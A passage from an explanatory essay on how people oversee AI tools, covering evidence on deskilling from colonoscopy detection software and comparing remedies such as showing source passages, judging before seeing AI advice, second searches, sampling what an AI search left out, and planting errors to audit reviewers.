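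The Norwegian study also can't rule out a loss of skill. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of roughly five points, which is close to the Polish figure. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. These doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some loss.

Other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after their hospital introduced it, though growing experience could also explain this. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

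All of this evidence concerns spotting things on a screen, so it is little help in judging whether people lose the ability to weigh evidence. Delegating a literature search could weaken skills more than using colonoscopy software, because a doctor using the software still examines the whole bowel, while someone who delegates a search may stop searching altogether. Lawyers learn which court decisions matter partly by reading many unimportant ones. If AI does that reading for new lawyers, they may never learn enough to notice what a search missed. This is plausible, but no study here has tested it.

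### What each remedy catches and costs

Four remedies come up repeatedly in this research. The costs below are for the lawyer with 18 decisions, assuming that the collection holds another 1,000 that the AI didn't return:

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the original passages | False claims about decisions the AI found | Decisions it didn't find | Up to 54 minutes |
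| Judging before seeing the AI's view | Wrong recommendations | Most omissions from the search | Time to form a view |
| An independent second search | Missing decisions that another route can reach | Decisions that both searches miss | A whole extra search |
| Sampling what the AI left out | A search that misses a lot | One or two missing decisions | Five hours for 100 decisions |

Showing the overseer source passages is the easiest remedy, and it worked better than AI explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment. But a passage can only come from a document that the search returned. Most of the severe errors in AI treatment plans were omissions, so much of the danger would remain if passages were the only remedy.

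In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) had twenty students look for cancers on mammograms with software that sometimes marked the wrong spot or nothing at all. The students missed fewer cancers overall when they gave an answer before seeing the marks. Nearly all of the benefit came from cases where the software had marked the wrong spot. When it had marked the right spot, students who judged first missed slightly more cancers than when they saw the marks from the start. When it had marked nothing, judging first made no significant difference. In another experiment, students could choose whether to see the marks after giving their first answer. They chose to see them on only 34% of the mammograms, so an optional check may go mostly unused.

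Results from students may not hold for radiologists, but they suggest that judging first protects better against bad advice than against omissions. In a document search, listing the expected sources before looking at the results would help the overseer notice if a well-known decision is missing.

Sampling is the only one of the four remedies that directly checks what the AI rejected. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes the method. People read random samples of the documents a search returned and of those it didn't, then estimate what share of the relevant documents the search found. The lawyer could draw 100 of the 1,000 decisions that the AI left out. If only two of the 1,000 are relevant, there is an 81% chance that her sample contains neither and she spends five hours finding nothing. If 50 are relevant, the sample will almost certainly contain at least one. Sampling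 therefore suits a law firm testing a tool better than a lawyer checking a single case. It also requires a fixed collection, because nobody can draw a random sample from everything on the web that a chatbot didn't mention.

A simulation of food benefits in the United States shows why it matters to check cases that AI doesn't flag. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), AI flags cases that may contain a payment error, and staff review them. Even if the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions would meet their target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, compared with 27 if staff also reviewed unflagged cases. These numbers depend on the researchers' assumptions, but the same problem arises whenever reviewers see only flagged cases, because they miss the types of error that the AI can't detect.

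An organization can also test its reviewers by planting errors. Evans and colleagues suggest using inserted mammograms like theirs as a routine audit, since the hospital already knows the right answers. Planting many errors at once might also improve the reviewers' work for a while. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked added short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also led to more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* likewise calls the tendency to miss rare targets stubborn.

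The lawyer has to verify every decision she cites, but she will rarely cite all 18 that the AI found. If she plans to cite nine, she can verify them in 27 minutes. She could use the 27 minutes she would have spent on the other nine to follow up the decisions that her nine cite, and later decisions that cite them. Unlike checking the other nine, this could turn up a decision that the AI missed, though it won't show how many are still missing.
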